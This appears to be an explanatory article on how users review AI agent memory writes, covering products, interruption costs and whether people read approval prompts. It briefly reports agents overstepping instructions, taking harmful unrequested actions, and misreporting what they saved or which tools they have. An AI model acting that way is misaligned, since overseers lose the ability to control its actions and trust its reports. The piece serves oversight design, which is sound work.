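# Approving each AI agent memory as it is written, or reviewing them together later

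## How an agent's memory is stored, reviewed and used

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and choosing each next step based on the results. The model works from its context, the text it is given at each step, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. A session is one continuous conversation or task run. When a session ends, the program clears the context, so in the next session the user has to repeat information such as which database the project uses and how long replies should be.

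Agent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. It is mostly short notes in ordinary sentences, kept in a file or a database. The notes don't change the model itself. The program adds them to the model's context along with everything else. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code keeps notes of this kind, describes them as context for the model and says they are not enforced. A bad note therefore doesn't force the agent to do anything, but it influences what the agent does in every session that loads it, often long after the user has forgotten the conversation it came from.

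Several products let users check what goes into an agent's memory. Some ask the user to approve each memory write (one addition, change or removal) as it happens. Others let the writes accumulate and show the user a list later.

Suppose a developer has to repair a broken checkout page late on a Friday afternoon. Her automated tests, which normally run before new code reaches customers, take twenty minutes, so she tells her agent to skip them and deploy the fix to customers immediately. The fix works, and the agent stores the note "user prefers to deploy without running tests".

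The note is wrong, though it has some basis in what happened: she made an exception under pressure, which the note describes as a habit. Nobody attacked the system, and an automatic filter would probably miss the mistake. The scanner in Hermes Agent, a product described below, blocks entries that look like hidden instructions or attempts to steal credentials, and this note looks like neither. The developer is best placed to see the mistake.

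### Who writes the notes

Hermes Agent is a general-purpose agent from Nous Research. People use it by typing in a command-line window or through messaging apps such as Telegram. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes a deliberately small memory store made up of two text files. One holds up to 2,200 characters of the agent's own notes on the machine and the projects, and the other holds a user profile of up to 1,375 characters. The first file typically has 8 to 15 entries and the second 5 to 10, which works out at roughly 140 to 275 characters per entry, or a sentence or two.

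The agent writes to these files during a task, without waiting for a request. It uses a memory tool that can add an entry, change part of one, or remove one. Its guidance is to save preferences, corrections, project conventions and finished work, and to skip trivia and temporary details. The Friday note would go into the user profile as a preference.

After a turn, Hermes can also run what Nous Research calls a background self-improvement review, which replays the conversation and may save something the agent did not save at the time. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, described a similar "sidecar" arrangement, in which a separate model monitored the user's conversations and extracted memories, while the main agent could also store them itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled job that looks for patterns across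 many past sessions and revises the memory based on them.

The process that writes a memory affects whether the user is still there to review it. When the agent writes it during the task, the remark it came from is a few lines up on the screen. After a background pass, the user may have closed the window. A scheduled job may combine remarks from sessions weeks apart.

A review screen has to draw on the memory writes themselves, because the agent's own account of what it has saved is unreliable. Nous Research warns that small models, below roughly 30 billion parameters, often reply that they will remember something but never call the memory tool. The background review can also save entries without reporting them in the chat, if the user has switched off its notices.

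Writes can also remove information, and a reviewer who sees only new entries misses the loss. When a Hermes file is full, the tool returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove old entries before it can add a new one. To fit the Friday note in, it might delete an entry such as "always run the full test suite before a release", which would do as much damage as the note. Hermes used to offer a replace action, but Nous Research withdrew it because models treated it as find-and-swap and wiped out the other facts in the same entry.

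### When a write takes effect

Either the program loads the agent's notes once, at the start of a session, or the agent searches for them as it works.

Hermes loads both files into the system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context, and normally keeps that block unchanged during a session to limit costs. Model providers can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so a mid-session change would lose that saving. Hermes saves a new note to disk immediately, but the note does not appear in the prompt of any session already open, including the current one. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* describes an exception: when a conversation grows so long that Hermes has to compress it, Hermes can rebuild the prompt and include the new notes. Claude Code treats the instruction files that users write for it in a similar way. According to Anthropic,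 a mid-session edit takes effect in the next session, unless the user first compacts the conversation or opens the file through the memory command.

An agent can also search its stored memories instead of loading them at the start of a session. Cloudflare's *Agent Memory*, a storage service for people who build agents, extracts memories from conversations and lets an agent recall them when it needs something that its current context lacks. As soon as the service has stored a note, the next matching query can return it, even in the same session or in another one already running. But a searched note reaches the model only when a query matches it, while a loaded note is in the model's context every time, whatever the task.

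Some systems load part of an agent's memory at the start of a session and open other parts on demand. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes at the start of each session. The blog post *Claude Code Memory* explains that the loaded file serves as an index and that the agent opens separate topic files when it needs them. The same sentence can therefore take effect at different times, depending on which file it is saved in.

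How soon the Friday note needs review depends on how it reaches the agent. If the developer runs Hermes from the command line, every launch is a new session, so the note takes effect the next time she starts the program, perhaps that same evening. If she uses Telegram, the chat counts as one session that survives restarts and can run for weeks, so the note may have no effect until she resets the chat or Hermes compresses it. If the agent instead searches a store of memories, it could retrieve the note for a second deployment on Friday afternoon. A review at six o'clock would be early enough in the first two cases but too late in the third. The exposure window is the period in which an unreviewed note can affect the agent, and its length depends on how notes reach the agent as much as on the reviewer's diligence.

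Deleting the note does not delete that afternoon's conversation, either. Hermes keeps all past conversations in a searchable database, separate from the two memory files, and a search returns the original messages. An agent that looks up earlier deployments could still find the developer's instruction to skip the tests, but at least alongside the messages about the broken checkout page, which the note left out.

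### Four arrangements for review

A staged write is one that the program withholds from the agent until someone approves it. The agent can use a live write at once, before anyone has reviewed it. An approval prompt shows the user a single write for approval as it happens, and a digest lists several for later review. These combine into three arrangements, and a notice alone is a fourth.

| Arrangement | When the agent can use the note | What the user has to do | If the user does nothing |
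|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | After the user accepts it | Answer one request during the work | The note stays out |
| Digest of staged writes | After the user accepts it | Go through a list later | The note stays out |
| Digest of live writes | At once, or from the next session | Go through a list later | The note stays in |
| Notice only | At once, or from the next session | Nothing | The note stays in |

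Hermes can produce all four, depending on its settings and on where the user talks to it. Its approval setting, `write_approval`, is off by default, so the agent adds notes without approval. When a user turns it on, the command line shows an approval prompt for each write the agent makes during the conversation. The entries are short enough to appear in full in the prompt.

When each memory is approved as it is written, the developer gets the request on Friday afternoon, while the checkout is still down. She knows exactly why she skipped the tests, and she won't be better informed later. But she has very little time, and the proposed note looks like a fair description of what she has just done, so a quick reader will approve it. That can happen on the first prompt, before approval fatigue (the decline in attention as requests add up) has set in.

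Microsoft (2026) chose the same arrangement for its Visual Studio programming environment, where the built-in assistant, Copilot, asks for confirmation before it saves or updates a memory. Houghton (2026), the Microsoft employee who wrote the announcement, explained in a comment beneath it that a tool looks for potential memories in the user's prompts, such as corrections to Copilot. The tool could easily mistake an instruction like "Skip the tests" for a correction. Copilot can also merge what it learns into a shared code repository's instruction file, where a hurried approval would set a rule for the developer's colleagues too.

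The same Hermes setting works differently outside the command line. On messaging platforms, in scripts, and in the background review, Hermes stages the writes for later review, and the user lists them with `/memory pending`. Hermes tags automatic writes. The user can approve or reject entries one at a time, or all together with the word "all". In this version of the example, the developer sees the note on Monday, among a handful of others. If she reads the list instead of simply approving everything, the sentence now looks plainly false to her because she is no longer under pressure.

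If the user never opens the list of staged notes, the good ones stay out of the agent's memory along with the bad, and the memory appears to be broken. Nous Research includes staged writes in its troubleshooting advice for users who told the agent to remember something and found that it had forgotten by the next session.

The memory store can also change while a write is waiting for approval. Hermes therefore records the full entry that a staged patch or removal refers to. If that entry has changed by the time the user approves, Hermes refuses the write and leaves it pending. Approval is off by default, but Hermes still stages patches and removals that come from the background review. The review can therefore add entries without the user's approval, but it can't change or delete them.

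Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, shortened the delay to a single turn. Its agents used to store memories that users could check only by opening the raw file, and Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) reports that low-quality entries piled up there. In the new flow, the agent drafts a memory, and the summary at the end of the turn shows a "1 Pending Memory" button. Clicking it opens a screen inside the chat where the user can approve, edit or discard the draft. Approval adds the draft to the workspace's long-term memory.

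This is between a prompt and a digest. The developer can finish her deployment first and look at the draft when the agent has stopped, while the afternoon is still fresh in her mind. The edit option suits her case particularly well because she could change the note to "ask before skipping tests" and keep something useful. Neither that post nor the changelog entry, Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025), specifies what happens to a draft that nobody opens. Anyone evaluating the product would want to test this, because the result determines whether the writes are truly staged.

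Cursor's memories began as a beta feature that users managed from a settings page, according to Cursor's *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*. Version 1.2, released in July 2025, added user approvals for background-generated memories "to preserve trust", as the official changelog, Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*, records. The forum announcement, *Cursor 1.2*, states that users could edit and approve memories before the agent used them, so these were staged writes. However, the changelog mentions approval only for background-generated memories. In the example, a Friday note from the sidecar model would have been held for approval, but a note that the main agent stored by itself might have been saved without it.

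That design did not last. According to a reply in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* (2025), Cursor deliberately removed the feature from version 2.1 onwards. The reply recommends exporting old memories into Rules, the instruction files that users maintain by hand. In a later thread, *Memory tool dissapeared*, about a version from January 2026, another reply says that only the management interface was removed and the feature still works through chat. Users there disputed this, one of them because the agent denied having any such tool. The two replies contradict each other, but on either account the screen for managing memories is gone, so the 2025 approval step is no longer a reason to choose Cursor. In another thread, *Can't clear memories*, a user found no way to remove the 32 memories that the agent still reported. If that report was correct, the agent was using notes that the user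 had no screen to review, which is worse than any arrangement in the table.

The digest can also cover a whole store at once. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how the scheduled job reads an existing memory store together with transcripts of past sessions and produces a new, reorganised store. It merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. The original store stays unchanged, so the user can inspect the new one and discard it. Developers can also let dreaming update the memory automatically. If an older entry requires tests before every deployment and the Friday note contradicts it, the newer Friday note could replace it. A reviewer looking at the tidy new store might not notice that the older entry was missing.

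With live writes, the agent gets a note before the user reviews it. Hermes handles new entries this way when approval is off. Its `/journey` command shows a timeline of what the agent has learned, where the user can edit or delete any memory. GitHub takes a similar approach with its Copilot agents. According to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), it turned memory on for individual subscribers in March 2026. Repository owners can review and delete stored memories at any time on a settings page. The owner may not be the person whose session produced the note, and an owner who was away on Friday has no way of knowing that the remark about tests was a one-off.

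GitHub adds a check that needs no human, in which Copilot's agents verify a memory when they are about to use it. GitHub (2026) says this takes a small number of simple read operations and adds no significant delay. In its example, the memory is a rule that an interface's version number must match in several places in the code, which an agent can confirm by opening the files. The Friday note is harder to check this way because no file in the repository is likely to record what the developer prefers.

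Live writes also need to be reversible. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, and a way for developers to return to an earlier version. The link to the session would help most on Monday, because it leads from the bare sentence about tests to the conversation about the checkout page.

Few of these are digests in the strict sense, though, because a digest presents someone with a list and prompts them for decisions. `/journey` and GitHub's settings page only make the list available, and the user has to think of opening it. A developer who never opens it is in the fourth arrangement, even if the product offers review.

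The fourth arrangement is a notice that requires no response. When the background review saves something, Hermes by default posts "Memory updated" in the chat. A verbose setting adds a preview of the change, and a third setting turns the notice off without stopping the writes. ChatGPT has shown a notice with the same wording since September 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that hovering over the notice brings up a link to the full list of memories, where users can delete any they don't want.

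Augment's newer product, Cosmos, also comes close to this. According to its documentation, Augment Code's *Memory*, the agent tells the user in interactive sessions when it remembers something, so that the user can correct or veto it. By default, Cosmos writes explicit human feedback directly to a file of curated knowledge. In an alternative mode, it first collects weaker signals in an evidence log and promotes a lesson only once the evidence is strong enough. That mode should filter out a lesson drawn from a single rushed afternoon, but in the default mode the instruction to skip the tests might well count as explicit feedback.

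A notice's wording affects how much it helps the developer. "Memory updated", at the bottom of a chat about a broken checkout page, gives her no reason to look further. The verbose version would show her the sentence about tests, and she could object immediately. If she is busy and scrolls past, the agent keeps the note and, in the next session that loads it, assumes she likes to deploy without tests.

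## Estimating what each approval prompt costs the user

Unlike a notice, an approval prompt makes the developer stop working. Suppose she is searching an error log when her agent asks whether to save "user prefers to deploy without running tests". She has to read the request, decide, respond and find her place in the log again, which might take fifteen seconds. But a popular figure for the time lost to an interruption is 23 minutes, and at that rate ten prompts would take up almost four hours of her day.

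Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, divided an interruption into stages that fit an approval prompt well. First comes an alert, such as a ringing phone, and the interruption lag is the time until the person turns to it. The person then deals with the interruption, which for a memory prompt means reading one note and deciding whether to keep it. The resumption lag is the time between finishing the interruption and doing the next step of the original task.

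The total time a prompt takes the user is the two lags plus the time she spends reading the note and deciding about it. But the developer would also have to read and decide if she found the note in a digest on Monday, so "overhead" here means only the two lags. The agent may also have to wait for her answer, which affects her only if she needs its result.

### Why resuming takes time

After the developer answers, she has lost her place in the log, though it is still on the screen and she still knows how to read it. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explained this loss with a theory of how people remember what they were about to do. They define a goal as a mental representation of an intention, such as "find the first failed payment". They argued that goals sit in ordinary memory, where they fade and compete with each other. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps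 suspended goals in a special store and gets them back intact.

Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what the person does. Trafton and colleagues used a simple formula for it:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time since the goal was formed. The goal's activation rises with frequent use and falls with time without use.

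Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer has been searching the log for 30 seconds and has thought of her goal 10 times, so its activation is ln(10/√30), or about 0.60. She then spends 20 seconds on the prompt without thinking about the log, and the activation falls to ln(10/√50), about 0.35. In those 20 seconds she thinks of her new goal, judging the note, 8 times, which gives it an activation of ln(8/√20), about 0.58. When she presses the key, judging the note is still more active in her memory than searching the log, the task she wants to return to.

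After answering an approval prompt, the user needs a cue to return to what she was doing. If she sees the log line she was reading, it adds activation to the goal she associates with it. According to Altmann and Trafton, this works only if the cue is available both when she suspends the goal and when she resumes it. Activation also fluctuates at random, so an old goal is sometimes the most active by chance, and she repeats or skips a step.

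The theory predicts that interruptions do more harm when they are longer or leave no room for thinking about the original task. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) confirmed both predictions in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found the same pattern when they interrupted people solving simple Tower of London problems, a type of puzzle psychologists use to study planning. In further experiments with this puzzle, *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) showed that people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the visual cues changed afterwards.

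A builder can act on this with little effort. Each prompt should hold one short note and appear beside or below the user's work without covering it. Once the user answers, the screen should look as it did before the prompt. A dialog that scrolls the log away, or a chat that jumps to the latest message, removes the cue the developer needs.

### How many seconds, and how many mistakes

Trafton and colleagues had 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory plan how to equip tanks for missions. The software interrupted them ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions, each time to classify objects on a radar-like display for about 30 seconds. Eight people got a warning 8 seconds before each interruption, and nine got none. The researchers then subtracted each person's normal time between clicks from the resumption lag, because people also pause to think when they aren't interrupted.

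In the first session, the warned group resumed about 4 seconds faster but had to wait through an 8-second warning. The researchers thought a warning of 1 or 2 seconds might work as well. The unwarned group caught up with practice, and by the third session the extra delay averaged slightly over one second, with no reliable difference between the groups. This is encouraging for memory prompts, which a regular user sees many times. The interruptions were also more disruptive than a good prompt would be, because the software moved the mouse cursor and deactivated every window to remove cues people might have used.

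In Altmann and Trafton's *Task Interruption*, people took 3.8 seconds to resume a complex task after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between actions without one. The interruption added about 2 seconds to the time they needed to take their next action.

An experiment with a voice assistant comes closer to the developer's situation. In *Multitasking with Alexa*, Edwards, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 24 students to copy or reword a paragraph by typing. At certain points, an on-screen message prompted them to ask an Amazon Echo a question, such as which mountain is the tallest. They listened to the answer, which lasted about 11 seconds, and went back to typing.

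| Typing task | Interruption lag | Resumption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a paragraph | 3.07 s | 3.64 s |
| Rewording a paragraph | 3.47 s | 5.56 s |

Both lags were longer when people had to think about what they were writing. A developer composing an instruction to her agent is much like the students who were rewording, while an interruption would disrupt her less if she were just watching output scroll past.

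These figures are probably too high for a memory prompt. The interruption lag includes the time the students took to read the question on the screen, and the researchers did not subtract normal typing pauses from the resumption lag. People who are rewording a text pause often anyway, so some of the 5.56 seconds would have passed without any interruption.

The time a user spends answering a prompt also doesn't capture its full effect. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested 300 students on a task with seven steps in a fixed order, which the letters of the word UNRAVEL helped them remember. Each step required a small decision about letters and digits on the screen, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the computer interrupted the students and had them type a few characters.

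| Average length of interruption | Steps out of order just after it | Steps out of order otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 s | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 s | 4.3% | 2.0% |

An interruption of less than three seconds, about as long as one step of the task, doubled the rate of these errors. But the students hardly slowed down. After the longer interruptions they took 3.04 seconds for the next step instead of 2.73, and after the shorter ones the difference disappeared. They carried out whichever step they chose as well as before, but they lost their place in the sequence more often. After the longer interruptions, they repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one.

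This could matter a great deal to a developer deploying a fix by hand, because a prompt that appears partway through an ordered list of commands might lead her to run one twice. In the experiment, interruptions added between 2.3 and 4 such errors per hundred interruptions. If each error takes two minutes to fix, that averages 3 to 5 seconds per prompt. If each takes an hour, as repairing a database she has updated twice might, the average is 83 to 144 seconds, far more than the lags. These error rates may not carry over, because a command window shows what she has already run, while the UNRAVEL screen didn't show completed steps.

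Interruptions don't always damage the result. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* describes an experiment in which an interruption did not make people's choices worse overall. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished sooner when someone kept interrupting them.

In the experiment, 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager who had come back from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of twelve emails. In two batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions either about human resources or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times below exclude the time spent on the interruptions.

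| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for twelve emails | 22.77 min | 20.31 min | 20.60 min |
| Errors in the emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, on a 20-point scale | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration, on a 20-point scale | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |

Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for them. Interrupted participants also wrote slightly shorter emails, and they felt worse after only about 20 minutes of work. The researchers acknowledged that people might still lose time right after each interruption and make it up later, which their measurements could not show.

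A team that compares total task time with and without memory prompts might find no difference, or even a gain, while its users are more stressed and frustrated. The related questions were no less disruptive than the unrelated ones, so this experiment doesn't support the assumption that a prompt about the current task burdens users less because they are already thinking about it.

### Where the 23-minute figure comes from

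UC Irvine's online summary of a *Forbes* article gives the popular claim that it takes over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" after an interruption. It credits Gloria Mark, a professor there who also led the email experiment. The claim does not come from that experiment, in which almost 23 minutes was the time people needed for twelve emails without interruptions.

The figure comes from observing people in offices. Mark told Gallup that her team followed 36 managers, analysts, software developers and others for three days and timed everything they did to the second. People resumed 81.9% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They usually worked on about two other things first. Slides from a talk by Mark (2008), *The Challenges of Multitasking*, repeat the figure and give the number of other activities as 1.92.

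*No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a published paper from the same project, reports a slightly different number. On average, its 24 participants, all from one company, took 25 minutes and 26 seconds to return to interrupted work and worked on 2.26 other activities in between. *Managing Currents of Work* (González and Mark, 2005) added twelve people from a second company, for a total of 36, so the 23-minute figure seems to be the average for the larger group.

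People spent most of those minutes on other work, and these studies did not measure 23 minutes of failing to concentrate. In the 24-person study, people spent about 11 minutes on an activity before switching, and 2.26 activities of that length take 25 minutes, almost the entire gap. The same rough calculation for the larger group accounts for about 20 of the 23 minutes. Mark explained in an interview with Capuano for UC Irvine's podcast that people get interrupted, work on one other thing and then another, and eventually return to the first project.

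There are other reasons why the figure can't be used for a memory prompt:

- The 24-person study looked only at interruptions that took people to a different area of work. A note about the deployment concerns the work the developer is already doing.
- About half the interruptions were people's own decisions to stop, and many of these were personal, a category that included lunch and breaks.
- The standard deviation was 54 minutes and 48 seconds, more than twice the average. Some very long absences must have pulled the average up, so it describes few actual cases.
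- Mark told Gallup that the team had repeated one of its other analyses without interruptions of two minutes or less, because people should be able to reorient themselves after those. A memory prompt is well under two minutes.

The field studies do point to a real risk, however. People said it was harder to return to a task when other windows had covered it, while a blinking cursor after the last typed word showed them immediately where they had left off. If a prompt reaches the developer as a phone notification, she may answer it and then open her messages, starting a much longer break to which the few seconds measured in laboratories no longer apply.

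*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10 to 15 minutes when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture and security, and attributes them to Meyer and colleagues (2024). These figures are second-hand, and the paper doesn't say how long the interruptions were or how recovery was measured, so they shouldn't go into a calculation. A programmer who loses a complicated picture of a system could plausibly need minutes to rebuild it, but these figures don't show whether a one-sentence note is enough to make her lose it.

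Developers who use AI tools may be switching between windows more than they used to. *Evolving with AI* (2026), an analysis of developer logs, counted how often people returned to their programming environment from another window. The number rose by 6.4 a month among AI users and fell by 7.6 a month among others. In the accompanying survey, about as many people thought AI had reduced their switching as thought it had increased it. The logs don't measure how disruptive each switch is, but they suggest that a memory prompt often reaches someone who has just returned from another window.

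### Prompts between steps and in the middle of them

How much a prompt disrupts the developer depends on when it appears. Between two steps, she has little in mind to lose. Adamczyk and Bailey, and later Iqbal and Bailey, studied whether interruptions are less harmful between steps than in the middle of one. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises research finding that interruptions at natural task boundaries reliably disrupt people less, and that randomly timed ones make the work feel more demanding. *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (2021) gives everyday examples of these boundaries, such as just after finishing a sentence in an email or switching on the toaster.

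*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a field study in which 15 professional developers worked for five days with an assistant that made 229 unprompted suggestions about code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, when a developer has just saved a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, for instance after they had declined an edit.

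This shows when developers are willing to look at a suggestion, which is related to cost but doesn't measure it. They were also free to ignore the suggestions, whereas a approval prompt that requires a yes or no can't be ignored. A user who would have dismissed it may press whichever key makes it disappear.

Agents work in turns, which gives them a breakpoint that older office software lacked. The user waits or does something else while the agent runs, then looks at the result when it stops. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and seven mentioned their phone or social media.

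A prompt disrupts users who are watching the agent less than users who have switched to other work. Someone who is watching has already stopped her own work, so she turns to the prompt quickly and has almost nothing to resume. She may even welcome the distraction. Someone who has switched to writing a report has to leave it, remember what the agent was doing, judge the note, and then find her place in the report.

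The people Pu and colleagues interviewed did not want anything to pop up while they waited, which is a reason not to fill every wait with memory reviews. The researchers then built a side panel that showed the agent's decisions and some suggestions, and tried it with 16 people. Participants felt less fragmented and switched away less, but reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the main conversation. A memory note shown without the remark it came from would probably cause the same problem.

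The safest moment to prompt the user is therefore the end of the agent's turn, when they come back to read the result anyway. Augment Code's review button already appears then, whereas the command-line prompt in Hermes can interrupt at any point in the task. Waiting until the end of the turn delays the review by minutes at most, much less than a daily digest would.

### What happens while the agent waits

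An approval prompt can also pause the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies agent safeguards, and approval during a run is the only category that pauses the agent for a human decision. Most of the 15 systems it covers ask about one command or call at a time, and memory prompts add to these prompts.

If the developer answers within 15 seconds, the agent loses 15 seconds. If she has gone to a meeting, it may lose an hour, even though she spends no more attention on the note when she gets back. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs a model's actions, compares three ways of handling an unanswered request:

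- The program can treat silence as a refusal after some time. The agent carries on, but the program has answered for the user.
- It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the user and stalls the agent's turn.
- It can wait and send one reminder. The turn can still stall, but the user at least hears about it.

How much a stall matters depends on the job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams running agents in their businesses often set the longest acceptable delay in minutes. Only 5 of the 20 deployments it examined in detail needed real-time responses, and some ran their requests in hourly or overnight batches. A stall matters much more when the job is fixing a broken checkout page, because the business loses sales every minute.

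An agent rarely needs to wait for approval of a memory write. Unlike a command, whose output the agent needs for its next step, a note for later sessions can be saved after the agent has moved on. A builder can stage the write and leave the prompt open while the agent keeps working, so no time is lost waiting. The exception is an agent that searches its memory during the task and might need the note again a few minutes later.

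### An estimate in seconds

None of the research described here timed people approving agent memories, so any estimate for a memory prompt has to be put together from measurements of other tasks. Some closely related measurements are also missing. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a display for spoken conversations with an agent, notes that its authors know of no measurement of how people resume such a conversation after an interruption.

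The estimate assumes that the user is at the screen, the note is a sentence or two, and their work stays visible and they go straight back to it. A typical Hermes entry is about 25 to 50 words. Reading one takes 6 to 12 seconds at four words a second, an ordinary reading speed. The table also includes a guess of 2 to 5 seconds for the decision and the keypress.

| Part of the cost | Low | High | Where the numbers come from |
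|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption lag | 1 s | 3.5 s | Low: a guess for someone already watching the agent. High: Edwards and colleagues, rewording |
| Reading and deciding | 8 s | 17 s | Length of a Hermes entry, plus the guess for deciding |
| Resumption lag | 1 s | 5.5 s | Low: Trafton and colleagues, after practice. High: Edwards and colleagues, rewording |
| **Overhead (the two lags)** | **2 s** | **9 s** | |
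| **Total attention** | **10 s** | **26 s** | |

The overhead of one memory prompt is therefore about 2 to 9 seconds, and 5 seconds is a reasonable starting value. Reading and deciding take most of that time, so a shorter note saves more time than a cleverer prompt. The developer could read the seven-word Friday note in two seconds, but she would need longer to realise that it is false.

Some prompts will burden the user far more than the range suggests. It leaves out stress, mistakes in a sequence of steps, the loss of a complicated train of thought, and breaks that grow because the user drifts to something else. The estimated reading time could also be too low if a note needs checking. In the five-day field study, developers spent an average of 45.4 seconds interpreting the assistant's unrequested suggestions, although those were about code and contained more to understand.

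A builder can replace most of these numbers with a few weeks of logs. The program needs to record four moments for each prompt:

- when the prompt appears on the screen
- when the user turns to it, for example by bringing the window to the front or moving to the prompt
- when the user answers
- when the user next does something in the original task

The gaps between these moments are the interruption lag, the time spent reading and deciding, and the resumption lag. The second moment, when the user turns to the prompt, is the hardest to detect, because someone already looking at the window may give no sign before answering. For those users, it is better to report the first two gaps as one number than to guess where the first ends. Each prompt also needs its own identifier, so that the program doesn't match an answer to the wrong request when several are open.

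The builder should subtract the user's normal pause between actions from the resumption lag, as Trafton and colleagues did. Otherwise the estimate includes ordinary thinking time. The results should show the median and the slowest tenth as well as the average, because one person who goes to lunch with a prompt open can badly distort the average. They should show these figures separately for users who were watching the agent and users who were busy elsewhere.

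To test whether the prompts cause mistakes, which timing alone won't show, the builder could show a random half of the prompts immediately and hold the rest until the end of the agent's turn, then compare how often users repeat, undo or skip a step in the minutes after a write. These errors are rare, so it may take thousands of writes to see a difference. A short question about stress and frustration at the end of the session would cover the strain that users in the email experiment hid by working faster. The builder should analyse the first week separately, because people get quicker at resuming with practice. They may also get quicker because they have stopped reading the notes, and the timestamps won't show which is the cause.

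## Checking whether users read the prompts they approve

A user who has stopped reading memory prompts still spends a few seconds on each one but no longer keeps bad notes out of the agent's memory.

Most research on whether users read the prompts they approve concerns prompts that aren't about memory, such as requests to run a command or warnings about a phone app. Users did poorly enough in those studies that a builder shouldn't assume people read memory prompts.

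### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of permission prompts, the requests for approval that Claude Code shows before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

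The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

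Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed the same throughout.

The drop in the catch rate to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might prevent the drop, but nothing in this study suggests that it would raise the catch rate far above 17%.

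The drop may also partly reflect who was still answering. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of those who had already answered 50. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

The study also doesn't separate people who didn't read the command from people who read it but didn't see the danger. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in the text but as developers in the chart caption, so it is hard to judge how well they knew such commands.

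Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. In his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, especially those about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

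An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, made a more cautious case for replacing people. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, and described it as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The 13.6% therefore describes how people usually answer prompts, and a careful reviewer could do much better.

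Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may come partly from the kind of work people do in each mode.

### Approvals in everyday use

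Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in its earlier post. Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are clicking carelessly. If 3% of the requests deserved a refusal, someone who read every word and judged perfectly would also approve 97%.

The figure looks worse when compared with the rejection rate for plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. So users of the same product do object when asked about something larger. A plan comes up once, covers many steps, and concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows better than the agent does.

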